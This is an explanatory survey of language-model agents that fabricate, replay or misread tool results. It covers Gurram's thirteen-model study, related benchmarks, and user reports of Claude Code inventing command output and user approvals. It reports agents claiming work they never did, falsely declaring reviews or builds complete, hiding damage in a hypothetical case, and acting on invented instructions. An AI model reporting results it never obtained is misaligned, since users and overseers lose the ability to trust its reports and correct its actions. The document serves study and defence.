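# Fabricated, replayed and misread observations by language-model agents

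## How an agent observes its surroundings, and how observation fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries them out and returns the results as text. People use such agents to write and repair code, search the web, query databases and administer machines. The model's request for an action is a tool call, and the text that comes back is an observation. The model's context is all the input it has when it writes its next words, including earlier observations and its own earlier output.

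An agent of this kind knows the world only through the text in its context and what it absorbed in training. It can't walk over and look at the cable, as a human engineer who doubts a status display can. If the text in its context is missing, out of date or misunderstood, the agent may still write a confident sentence about the state of a machine, and its user will often have nothing else to go on. Researchers class most such failures as hallucination, a term they first used for language models that produce text unsupported by their input or by the facts. In an agent, a false statement can also lead to a wrong action, because the agent's next action depends on it.

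### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that works on the user's computer. The harness first assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each accepts, a description of the working directory, and the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, it calls a shell command that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command and appends the model's reasoning, the tool call and the command's output to the prompt. The call and the output share an identification number. The harness then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which may make another tool call. The loop can continue for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model writes a message with no tool call.

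Codex sends the full history with every query, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The output of a command run at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 60, word for word. In the format Bolin shows, the output is stored with an identification number but no timestamp. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it once the history passes a set threshold. From then on, the model works from a condensed version of what its tools returned.

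The harness also relies on the model's own report to decide when the loop ends. In Bolin's example, the model sends the closing message "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the harness returns control to the user. His description includes no step that compares this message with the files on the disk. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, puts a validation stage between the action a model proposes and its execution, where software tests the proposed call against the tool's specification and the operator's rules. This stage can stop a malformed or forbidden call, but it can't catch a false statement that a command succeeded, because such a statement involves no call.

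### Results and the model's own words are both tokens

A language model receives messages as a single sequence of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which the company's openly published gpt-oss models use, describes how such a sequence is laid out. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a short header names its source: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or a particular tool. To request a tool, the model emits a special token that means "call". The software running the model must then stop generation, execute the function, add the output to the sequence under a header with the tool's name, and start generation again. In the guide's weather example, the model's reasoning, its request and the returned reading of 20 degrees follow one another in the same sequence, and the header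 marks the reading as having come from outside.

Companies differ in how they separate tool results from other messages. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the interface to the Claude models has no separate role for tools, and results appear in labelled blocks inside ordinary user and assistant messages. When a tool runs on the developer's side, the developer's program executes it and returns the result in a new user message.

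A model generates text by predicting what comes next, and a request for the weather is usually followed by a weather report. Prediction alone doesn't make the model wait for a tool to supply that report, so training or the harness has to make it wait. Older designs relied heavily on the harness. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* told developers to set a stop sequence, a string of characters that halts generation, so that the model would stop writing after its tool call.

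Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in a course on building agents, shows a model fabricating an observation. The prompt described a tool called get_weather and told the model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, to write its thought, then its action, and then to expect an observation that would be "the source of truth". When asked about London, the model wrote a correct request, then wrote the observation itself, partly cloudy and 12°C, and gave that to the user as its final answer. No function had run, because none existed at that point in the lesson.

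The lesson then repeats the query with a stop sequence that halts the model after its request, just before the word "Observation:". The student runs a function and pastes in the output, and the model answers that London is sunny with low temperatures. The function is a stub that returns the same sentence for any city, so neither answer was based on the actual weather. The two final answers have the same form, so a user who saw only those could not tell which one came from a tool. A stop sequence interrupts a model that has begun to write an observation in the expected place, but it does not prevent a model from skipping the call and stating in ordinary prose what a command supposedly returned.

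The labels in the stream affect how a model treats a claim. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong intermediate step in a model's own reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the identical string as a user message, a tool response or an entry in a memory block. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label led the model to name and reject the claim more often by a statistically significant margin, and the largest increase in each of those ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the planted arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 87 per cent of them in the memory block. An outside label does not guarantee a large improvement, since the tool label raised the same model's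 rate by only 3 points.

The experiment used sums and ordering puzzles on models that newer ones have since overtaken, and it did not test invented tool results. The outside versions gave the model a second copy of the claim as well as a new label. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that an agent that has written a false result into its own reasoning will seldom call it false later, even where it could have worked out the right answer. Chen and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final figure without mentioning the wrong step.

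### True state, observation and belief

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of research on the subject, describe the loop with a standard piece of decision theory, the partially observable Markov decision process. It models an agent that must act without seeing the state of the world directly. At step $t$ the world is in a true state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which is a partial view of that state, and maintains a belief $b_t$, its working picture of how things stand. Given a goal $g$, one round of the loop runs as follows:

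- The agent forms a plan from its belief and the goal: $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$.
- It turns the plan into an action: $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$.
- The world moves to a new state with probability $T(s_t, a_t)$. A command to turn off the lights might succeed 90 per cent of the time and leave them on otherwise.
- The agent receives a new observation: $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$.
- It updates its memory, and then its belief. A function called $L_B$ produces the new belief $b_{t+1}$ from the old one, the updated memory, the action, the new observation and whatever feedback the environment gave on the action.

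The first two lines do not include the true state. The agent plans and acts on $b_t$ alone, so a wrong belief influences its actions as much as a right one would. Each new belief also depends on the previous one, so a mistake can carry forward through many rounds.

The fourth line makes the observation depend partly on what the agent already believed, although the survey's definition of $Z$ includes only the state and the action. The narrower definition is better for an agent that works through text, because a machine's reply to a status command depends on the machine and the command, not on the agent's beliefs. If the content of an "observation" comes only from $b_t$, the agent has fabricated it.

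"Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about consciousness. The harness does not store $b_t$ in a file, so an investigator has to infer it from what the model wrote and did.

### Four agents report on port 12

Suppose an agent looks after a network switch, the device that connects the computers in an office to one another. Port 12, one of the sockets on the switch, is down and carries no traffic. A user asks whether the port is working, and the agent answers "port 12 is up". An agent could arrive at this wrong answer in four ways.

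The first agent reported that the port was up without running the status command. It had just configured the port, and configured ports normally come up. This is a fabricated observation, a result that the agent reports but no tool returned.

The second agent ran the command at step 3, when the port was up. During step 40, a technician disabled the port from another terminal. At step 60, the agent answered from the step-3 output, which was still in its context. This is a replayed observation, because the agent used $o_3$, an accurate view of $s_3$, as a view of $s_{60}$.

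The third agent ran the command just before answering and received the line "administratively up, line protocol down". The first half means that the configuration allows the port to operate, and the second half means that there is no working link. The agent treated the first half as the answer. This is a misread observation, because the observation is real and current and the failure is in $L_B$, the step from observation to belief.

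The fourth agent understood correctly that the port was down but reported the opposite. It ran the command and received "down". One of its earlier commands had put the port out of service, and it wrote "up" to hide the damage.

The survey sorts failures by the stage of the loop at which they arise, and its categories only partly fit these cases. It defines an execution hallucination as a claim to have completed a step that the agent never performed, which fits the first agent. But its two subtypes cover errors in the choice of tool (such as calling one that does not exist) and in the arguments (such as inventing a parameter), not invented results. Memorization hallucinations include reliance on outdated memories and fit the second agent well enough. The survey's example is an assistant that lists today's ten o'clock meeting under tomorrow. The survey attributes perception hallucinations to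 faulty sensors and poor encoding of images, as when an agent describes a chair as standing on the wrong side of a bookshelf. That category fits the third agent only loosely, because its text arrived intact. The fourth agent fits none of the categories, because Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as errors that arise spontaneously inside the agent's own processing.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test suite for agent hallucination, instead counts an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. The third agent was clearly unfaithful to the current observation. The second agent's case is harder to classify. If its own command had disabled the port at step 40, its answer would contradict its history. But a technician disabled the port, so the answer is false even though it agrees with everything the agent saw.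 The agent's mistake was to answer a question about the present without checking again, which a test of faithfulness to the context can miss.

### What may lie behind a false report

The three kinds of error describe what went wrong with an observation, but not the agent's state when it wrote its answer. There are four such states to distinguish.

In an honest error, something in the agent's context led it to believe that the port is up, and it reports what it believes. In plausible filler, the agent has no information about the port's state and, without checking, writes what such reports usually contain. The invented London weather appears to be an example. In a knowing misreport, the context says "down" and the agent believes it, but it writes "up" because the task called for a working port and this answer will get the task accepted. A malicious act is also knowing, but it serves an aim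 that the operators would reject, such as the fourth agent's concealment of the damage it had done.

The last two are similar, since both deceive the user, but they need different remedies. An operator can catch an agent that wants its work accepted by testing the port before accepting the work, but an agent with something to hide may interfere with the test.

The same kind of error can also arise from more than one of the four states. The agent that never ran the command might have treated the configuration step as proof (an honest error), filled in a missing result, or knowingly skipped the check to get the job approved. Even a replayed result could be deliberate, if the agent cited the old reading because it expected a new one to be worse. Weighing the evidence of intent is a separate problem, but it starts with the records of the run.

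### Three records of the same run

The transcript records what the model wrote and what it was shown. The harness log records the calls the harness executed, with their arguments, output and exit status, the number by which a program signals success or failure. The target-side record is the evidence held by the system the agent acted on, such as a switch's event log, saved configuration and traffic counters. Xu recommends logging every prompt, tool call, tool output and outcome, which would give an investigator most of the transcript and harness log, but the target-side record exists only if the switch kept it.

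| Agent | Transcript | Harness log | The switch's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No status call, or a "result" in the model's own text | No status command | Port down; no query from the agent, if the switch logs queries |
| Replayed | Status call at step 3 with output "up", none later | The same call, with its time | Port disabled after that time |
| Misread | Status call with "administratively up, line protocol down" | The same output | Port enabled but without a link when the agent checked |
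| Concealing | Status call with output "down" | The same output, and the earlier damaging command | A configuration change from the agent's session, then port down |

The harness log is the most reliable way to identify the first agent, because the harness adds an entry only when it executes something. A transcript is usually enough too, if it clearly separates tool messages from the model's text. If it doesn't, an invented observation in the correct format looks like a real one.

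For the second agent, the transcript and the harness log both show that the reading was old. The switch's event log shows that the port changed afterwards, but the other two records don't, because the technician worked from another terminal. Without the event log, an investigator would know that the reading was old and the report was false, but could not rule out that the status command gave a wrong answer at step 3.

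The third and fourth agents are the hardest to tell apart, because both ran the command, received an accurate result and reported the opposite. The wording of the output helps somewhat, since "administratively up, line protocol down" is easier to misread than a plain "down". The harness log and the switch's records also show that the fourth agent had earlier run a command that took the port out of service. It therefore had something to hide, but this doesn't show that it misreported the port deliberately. An agent that took the port down by accident and then misread "down" would leave the same entries in both records.

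Those two cases differ in the belief $b_t$, which none of the three records contains directly. The closest thing to it is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they act, but the user's copy may not include it. In the Codex format that Bolin describes, the user's machine receives the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt.

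## Results reported without running the tool: a study of thirteen models

The first agent in the port example reported a status that no tool had returned. Counting how often agents do this requires a log of the calls that actually ran and a known right answer for each task, but most evaluations only compare the agent's final answer with a reference text. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Bhaskar Gurram, an independent researcher, gave thirteen language models questions about weather, calendars, patients and shop products, along with simulated tools for answering them. Gurram had the right answers for most tasks and logs for most of the models. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 per cent of the runs ended in a reported result that no tool had produced.

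### Simulated tools and recomputed answers

The benchmark has 1,900 tasks on weather, calendars and medical records, 100 general-knowledge questions and 300 retail tasks. Each of the four tool domains has three tools, which are short Python functions such as get_weather, create_event and check_drug_interaction. Most of them compute their output from the arguments alone, so the same request always gets the same reply. Gurram could therefore rerun a logged call to see what the tool had returned. All 10,396 observations that he replayed matched the logs, apart from the run dates in forecasts. Sessions running at the same time shared the calendar, so for calendar calls he relied instead on the reply the agent had received.

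A program called the validator then scored each run with four checks:

- Tools: the agent executed every call the task required.
- Parameters: the calls ran with the right arguments.
- State: where the task was to change something, such as booking an appointment, the agent made the requested changes and no others.
- Answer: the final answer contains every required value, and the correct tool output supports every value it states.

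A run counts as correct only if it passes all the checks that apply to it. No human or language model takes part in the scoring. Gurram applied the validator to 33,583 traces, the stored records of single runs. For 12,673 of them, all from open-weight models, only the final answer and the number of steps remained, so the validator could run only the fourth check.

### How often the agents fabricated

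Under a separate rule, a run counts as a fabrication if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that would have required a tool. Empty answers, unfilled placeholders, refusals and statements of intent do not count.

Gurram compared the rule with a language-model judge on the 734 runs that had no tool call. The judge classified 96 per cent of the runs flagged by the rule as fabricated, but the rule caught only 66 per cent of the runs that the judge classified this way. The rates below are therefore best read as lower bounds, though no human has yet labelled these runs to check this.

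| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5 | 35.9–49.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5 | 32.0–45.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0 | 13.3–23.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0 | 9.8–30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0 | 12.4–22.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5 | 10.3–20.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0 | 7.4–16.1 |
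| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5 | 7.0–15.5 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0 | 3.2–18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5 | 3.8–10.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1–2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0–1.9 |

Models that skipped their tools more often generally fabricated more, but a model that skipped a tool didn't always invent its result. The judge found a fabrication in only 29 of the 120 runs where GPT-4o-mini made no call, compared with 28 of the 30 where GPT-4.1-mini made none. Model size doesn't explain much either, since Qwen2.5-7B had a lower fabrication rate than both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 model.

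GPT-4o's rate of zero comes from 50 runs, so its true rate could be several per cent. Hermes has the highest rate, but its step logs have not survived, so its figure is harder to check than Gemini's.

### An answer written before the tool could run

All thirteen models worked in a text format called ReAct, in which a line beginning "Action:" requests a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer:" ends the run. Gurram's harness set no stop sequence, and its parser, the code that reads the model's text, gave priority to a final answer wherever it found one. A question about the weather in Mumbai could then go wrong as follows:

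1. The model writes an action line that requests get_weather for Mumbai.
2. Nothing halts it there, so it continues and writes a final answer with a temperature in it.
3. The parser finds the final answer and ends the run.
4. The harness never executes the request, and the user receives the temperature.

The proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In all but seven of these, the model requested a tool and gave its final answer within a single piece of output. Some of those answers were placeholders or refusals, but the rest stated what the model expected the tool to return.

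The model seems to have filled the gap with plausible text rather than concealed anything, since it had requested the tool and there was no result to hide. The transcript alone could still mislead an investigator, who would naturally assume that the well-formed request just before the answer had run. A request can also lack a result for other reasons, such as a user cancelling the command.

Gurram suggests three remedies: a stop sequence after the action, a parser that rejects a final answer following an unexecuted action, or native function calling, in which the model emits its request in a structured form that the interface recognises. A stop sequence has to suit the model. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct agent in which Mixtral handled the standard format correctly but Llama 3 models kept generating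 text past the word "Observation", so the developers switched stop sequences according to the model.

The interface greatly affected how often Qwen2.5-14B called tools: it did so in 61 per cent of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5 per cent under native function calling. These rates do not measure fabrication, but a model that calls the tool has much less opportunity to make up its results.

Structured interfaces don't remove the problem entirely. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) used such interfaces to test 19 models, including newer models such as GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.3, on 750 tasks that required a tool. The models skipped the tool in 12 to 29 per cent of these tasks. Skipping the tool isn't always fabrication, because a model may answer from memory without claiming to have looked anything up. The models called the tool and then added invented data in only 0.1 to 2.4 per cent of tasks.

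Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, executed no clean calls on these tasks. They still began several answers with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. Soni left both out of the main ranking and warns that the parser may have lost some of mistral-7b's calls.

### Why ordinary scoring missed it

The benchmark's stored references describe the tasks and contain no answers. The reference for a weather question might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram's earlier scoring method accepted an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appeared near the start of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the reference's first few longer words. This method would accept an invented temperature for Mumbai as readily as a real one.

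Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 per cent on 306 tasks under text matching, but 5.6 per cent when the validator scored the same runs. The model had executed no tool in 94 per cent of the runs, and the validator classed 51 per cent as fabricated. Across the seven models with suitable records, scores ranged from 52.6 to 74.2 per cent under text matching and from 5.6 to 77.1 per cent under the validator, and the two rankings were almost unrelated.

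People made the same mistake when they judged runs from the references alone. Three annotators labelled 100 runs. The validator could score 85 of these, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority label on 18. The replayed tool output supported the validator in 16 of the 18 cases and was ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators accepted it.

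The benchmark's list of correct tool calls contradicted the question in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could check, so he derived the correct calls from the questions instead.

### One wrong argument

Gurram also tested what happens when a call runs with a wrong argument. The harness intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one value with another that the tool would accept, such as London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call. Gurram compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models.

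The error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. This second comparison is only descriptive, because it selects runs by what happened after the alteration.

Few agents recovered by noticing that the reply didn't fit their request and calling the tool again. The alteration turned 286 correct runs into wrong ones, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of the 157, its answer contained values that the correct tool output did not support. These errors are closer to misread observations than to fabricated ones, since the tool had returned a real result, though for an argument the agent hadn't written. Gurram's logs recorded both the argument the agent wrote and the one the harness executed. An investigator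 who had only the first would blame the agent for the switch.

The alteration barely changed Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate, which was 94.9 per cent without it and 95.4 per cent with it. The model hardly ever ran a tool, so there was seldom a call to alter. In the earlier version of the study, it had appeared to reject 95 per cent of the wrong arguments. A model that fabricates results can therefore score well on a robustness test that doesn't check whether calls were executed.

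The effect nearly disappeared under other scoring methods. A panel of three language-model judges found a rise of 2.5 points on the same pairs, and text matching showed a fall of 3.2 points.

### Real tools and a runtime monitor

Models might fabricate more often with simulated tools if they treat them less seriously than real ones. In a pilot, four OpenAI models ran 80 tasks each, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, which included web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8 per cent of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent of the runs with real tools. The difference was within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance.

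GPT-4.1 on its own did not meet that standard, because its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. Most of the individual differences arose before any tool had run, when the model called a tool in one run but not the other, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. The pilot used different tasks, so it doesn't validate the weather and calendar tools.

Gurram also built a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second tool or validation error, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no observation. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut the share of tasks answered wrongly, as measured by text matching, from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. However, it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have cut the share to 37.1 per cent.

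The validator could score 186 of the tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer. In a separate run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of these wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of that gap reflects variation between the two runs, but the result does not suggest that the monitor picks out wrong answers. The monitor also cannot detect a fabrication in a run with no tool call, because it has no observation to compare the answer with.

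### How far the study reaches

The mechanism is better established than the rates. It follows from the parser's rule, and it appears in the step logs of nearly every proprietary-model run without a tool call. The rates come from one harness and from thirteen models that newer ones have since replaced. The harness made the error more likely and omitted the list of arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram added that list, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2 to 54.5 per cent.

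One person designed and ran the study, and developed the validator while looking at parts of its data. The current version withdraws several claims made in the first two versions, including that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools and that a wrong argument spread with a probability of about 0.62. The scoring code behind the 0.62 figure did not measure spreading.

### When the tool runs and returns nothing usable

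Other studies ensure the agent's call goes through, then tamper with the result. They define fabrication more broadly than Gurram does, and their rates are not directly comparable with his or with one another.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini-2.5-Flash to call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and returned a result that did not provide it. With a typical operator's prompt, 14.1 per cent of responses on 688 items were dishonest by the study's definition. One of these gave a false reason for declining, and the rest presented a value without a warning.

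The rate of dishonesty depended heavily on how the tool failed. Under that prompt, the model was never dishonest when the reply was marked as an error, but the rate reached 45.3 per cent when the reply was marked "ok" and the value was blacked out. That figure overstates how often the model invented a value, because the definition of dishonesty also covers passing on the unusable text as if it were the answer.

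Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail. Over 2,100 runs, 17.3 per cent ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was highest, at 38.3 per cent, when the tool returned only part of the data. One agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 dollars when the right figure was 48,750, because it had received half the rows and added them up. It drew too broad a conclusion from a real observation rather than inventing one, and made an honest mistake if nothing in the output showed that rows were missing.

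The two studies had different results after plain error messages. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty with the operator's prompt, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 15.3 per cent after a refusal of permission. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the first study, the agent could get the value from only one tool, so after a failed call it could do little but report the failure. In the second, the agents could look for another route, which gives a weak model more chances to end up with a wrong number. When Kaynar and colleagues held the failure point fixed and returned an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 33 per cent of runs.

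Measured fabrication rates can depend heavily on how fabrication is defined. GPT-4o never fabricated in Gurram's count, but its rate was 55 per cent in Singh's *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026). Singh's tools returned empty or broken data with a success code, and Singh counted an answer such as "no transactions found" as a fabrication if it presented the empty reply as a real finding. But a successful query that returns an empty list often does mean that there are no records, so Singh's overall rate of 56.6 per cent does not measure the share of answers with invented data.

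Some defences worked better than Gurram's monitor. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its answer by stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. Every result in that benchmark was unusable, so the figures don't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a usable one.

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and some code to check the answer's values against the tool outputs, and let the agent revise its answer. Fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. Withholding answers could not alone have produced that rise. Fabrications fell proportionally much less when the data were partial, from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because an answer computed from half the rows does match what the tool returned.

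In other cases, the agent answered despite clear evidence of failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that failed to find a drug's dose, with "Dose found: None" in the log, and then gave a specific dose anyway. Gurram's mechanism can't explain this case, because the tool ran and its failure was in the context before the agent answered.

### Agents of 2026 in their own software

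None of these studies repeats Gurram's count on the leading models of 2026. The closest measurement concerns claims about work the agent did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how they did it. Eight were proprietary, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, and each of these ran in its maker's command-line program. The collections were small enough to fit in every model's context, and the researchers did not break any tools.

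In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Seeing even one line of a file counted as opening it. The agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews and Claude Fable 5 in 74 per cent. Grok-4.6 made it in only 10 per cent, but did not mention the gap in 66 per cent.

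Claiming to have read an unopened file is similar to fabricating an observation, although Smyth and colleagues did not count how often agents invented a file's contents. The claims also had consequences for the user, since agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

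The researchers made the five scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday use. Two other studies found similar behaviour on different tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the recorded state of the system and found rates of false success from 13 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models under pressure and also found agents that claimed to have completed a task after its execution had failed. Deception was most common in that test when someone in authority had given a directive or when a tool or file was corrupted.

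## Invented command output and invented attacks in Claude Code

In the studies so far, researchers chose the tasks and often broke the tools on purpose. From late May 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported similar failures in their everyday work. Claude Code works in a terminal or code editor, reading and editing files and running commands on the user's machine. Users saw it describe the output of commands that had never finished and, in a few sessions, report attacks that had never happened. Most of the reports concern Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May.

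The evidence consists of issues (public fault reports) that users filed on GitHub, other users' summaries of those issues, and a few first-hand accounts. These reports show that the failure occurs and suggest what triggers it. They can't show how often it occurs, because people write them when something has gone wrong and nobody counted the sessions without problems.

### From one failed command to invented output

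A model can request several tool calls in one turn, which saves time when the calls don't depend on one another. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Parallel tool use* explains that these calls have no set order, so a harness may run them all at once.

Until early June, a failed command in such a batch could lead Claude Code to cancel the other calls. A user who collects fault reports, yurukusa (2026), in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, traces much of the fabrication to this behaviour. Suppose the agent wants to check a remote server, run the project's tests and list the changed files. According to yurukusa's account, the failure would then unfold as follows:

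1. The model writes all three calls in one turn, and the harness starts them.
2. The server check fails and exits with an error status.
3. The harness cancels the other two calls.
4. Their results come back empty, or with a short notice of cancellation.
5. The model writes that the tests passed, as it had expected them to.

In the last step, the model fabricates an observation, inventing a result despite the harness's response. In Gurram's study, by contrast, the model wrote its answer before the harness could run anything.

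gptme's *Sibling Tool Call Errored Cascades from One Failed Tool in a Batch*, a troubleshooting note from an open-source agent project, reports that a cancelled call can return the message "Sibling tool call errored". This shows that another call failed, but not whether the cancelled command ran first. Anthropic advises developers to return an error for any call they skip, with a reason such as "Not executed: the preceding write_file call failed." If an agent reported a passing test after receiving such a clear message, ambiguity in the reply could not explain the mistake.

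yurukusa and The Prompt Shelf (2026), a website about coding agents, summarise the main issues on invented results as follows.

| GitHub issue | What the user reported |
|---|---|
| 63538 | After a partly cancelled batch, the model invented tool output and an instruction from the user |
| 63884 | The model described results before parallel tasks had finished, then changed code and pushed commits based on them |
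| 64247 and 64047 | One failed call cancelled the others in its batch |
| 64076 | The model reported a rise in test coverage from 70 to 95 per cent that no tool had measured, and cited a test run that did not exist |
| 63861 | The model declared a build verified without running the build or the tests |

Both summaries need some caution, because yurukusa sells a handbook on the subject, and The Prompt Shelf links to the wrong GitHub repository and calls the faults "confirmed" based on the users' reports. But the summaries agree on the central complaint, and the titles of issues 63538 and 63884, which yurukusa quotes in full, state it too. By 3 June, 15 people had reacted to issue 63538 and 11 to issue 63884.

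The invented user instruction in issue 63538 is potentially more serious than an invented test result, which misinforms the user. An invented instruction can lead the agent to do something nobody asked for and treat it as authorised.

In issue 63884, unlike the cancelled batches, the tools were still running when the model described their results. Yurukusa (2026) gives another example in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*. A user asked for a flight price, and the model answered 891 dollars per person before the search had returned. The search then gave about 645 dollars, so the invented price was 38 per cent too high, although Yurukusa describes it as roughly double. In other reports, the model promised to stop answering early but did it again in the next turn.

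### Anthropic's changes to the harness

Claude Code was cancelling parallel calls before Opus 4.8 existed. In early May, the software briefing Matins (2026) described how a text search that found nothing could stop an entire batch. The search program grep exits with status 1 when it finds no match, and the harness treated that as a failure and cancelled the harmless commands in the same batch. Some users appended "|| true" to their searches so that they always reported success. After a fix that month, a failed command that only read data no longer cancelled the others, but a failed command that wrote data still did.

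Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026) records a broader change on 2 June. From then on, a failed Bash command (one run in the system's command shell) no longer cancelled the other calls in its batch, and each call returned its own result. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (Ishikawa, 2026) attributes the change to that version. Anthropic presented it as an improvement to parallel calls and did not mention fabricated output.

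The change removed a common source of empty results, but if a model puts a command in the same batch as the check that should come first, a failed check no longer stops the command.

It also could not fix every kind of fabrication that users had reported, because in some of these reports the model had made no tool call for the harness to cancel. On 10 June, according to Yurukusa, a user inspected the raw transcript of a session and found that the model had claimed to use a tool without writing a tool call. On 12 June, a user of version 2.1.173 reported that the model claimed to have edited files and published a software release, again with no matching call in the logs.

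A missing log entry is good evidence only if the log is complete. Ishikawa notes that version 2.1.161 also fixed a fault that had silently dropped some tool results from Claude Code's telemetry, the usage data it sends to monitoring systems. The user who checked on 10 June used the session transcript instead, which is better evidence of whether the model wrote a call.

Yurukusa had found no announcement of a fix by 12 June. The Prompt Shelf reported in June that Anthropic had acknowledged stalled responses and high token use, but not the fabricated results or the false claims of verification.

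The closest thing to an acknowledgement from Anthropic is in the notes for a later release. Claude Code notifies the model when a background task finishes, and Anthropic changed this message to state that no human input has occurred. According to the notes, the change was meant to stop agents from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The notes don't link the change to issue 63538, but the invented user instruction in that issue is the same kind of error.

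### Broken calls that the model copies

Sometimes the model does try to call a tool, but writes the request in a form the harness can't recognise. *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, by edhiblemeer, describes this in long sessions in Japanese and matches it to GitHub issue 63875. The model wrote a stray word such as "count" or "court" in place of the marker that should open a tool call. The harness then treated the request as ordinary text, so file names and other arguments appeared in the chat. The model carried on as if the calls had succeeded.

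After the first broken call, the model kept making them because it copied the ones already in its context. The remedies edhiblemeer found support this explanation. Returning to a point before the first broken call helped, as did replacing the history with a summary. Reloading the full history brought the problem back, even though the connection to the tools had been working all along.

Edhiblemeer lists Windows, long sessions and Japanese text in the arguments as likely triggers. The issue describes the same conditions, but nobody varied them one at a time, so any of them may be incidental.

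TechNewsWorld reports a similar problem in a different system. The system's developers kept a compressed history of earlier turns, with markers showing where a tool had run. They expected the markers to remind the model to claim an action only if it had made a real tool call. After many turns, the model began to write the markers itself without running any tool. These false markers entered the compressed history, where they looked the same as the real ones.

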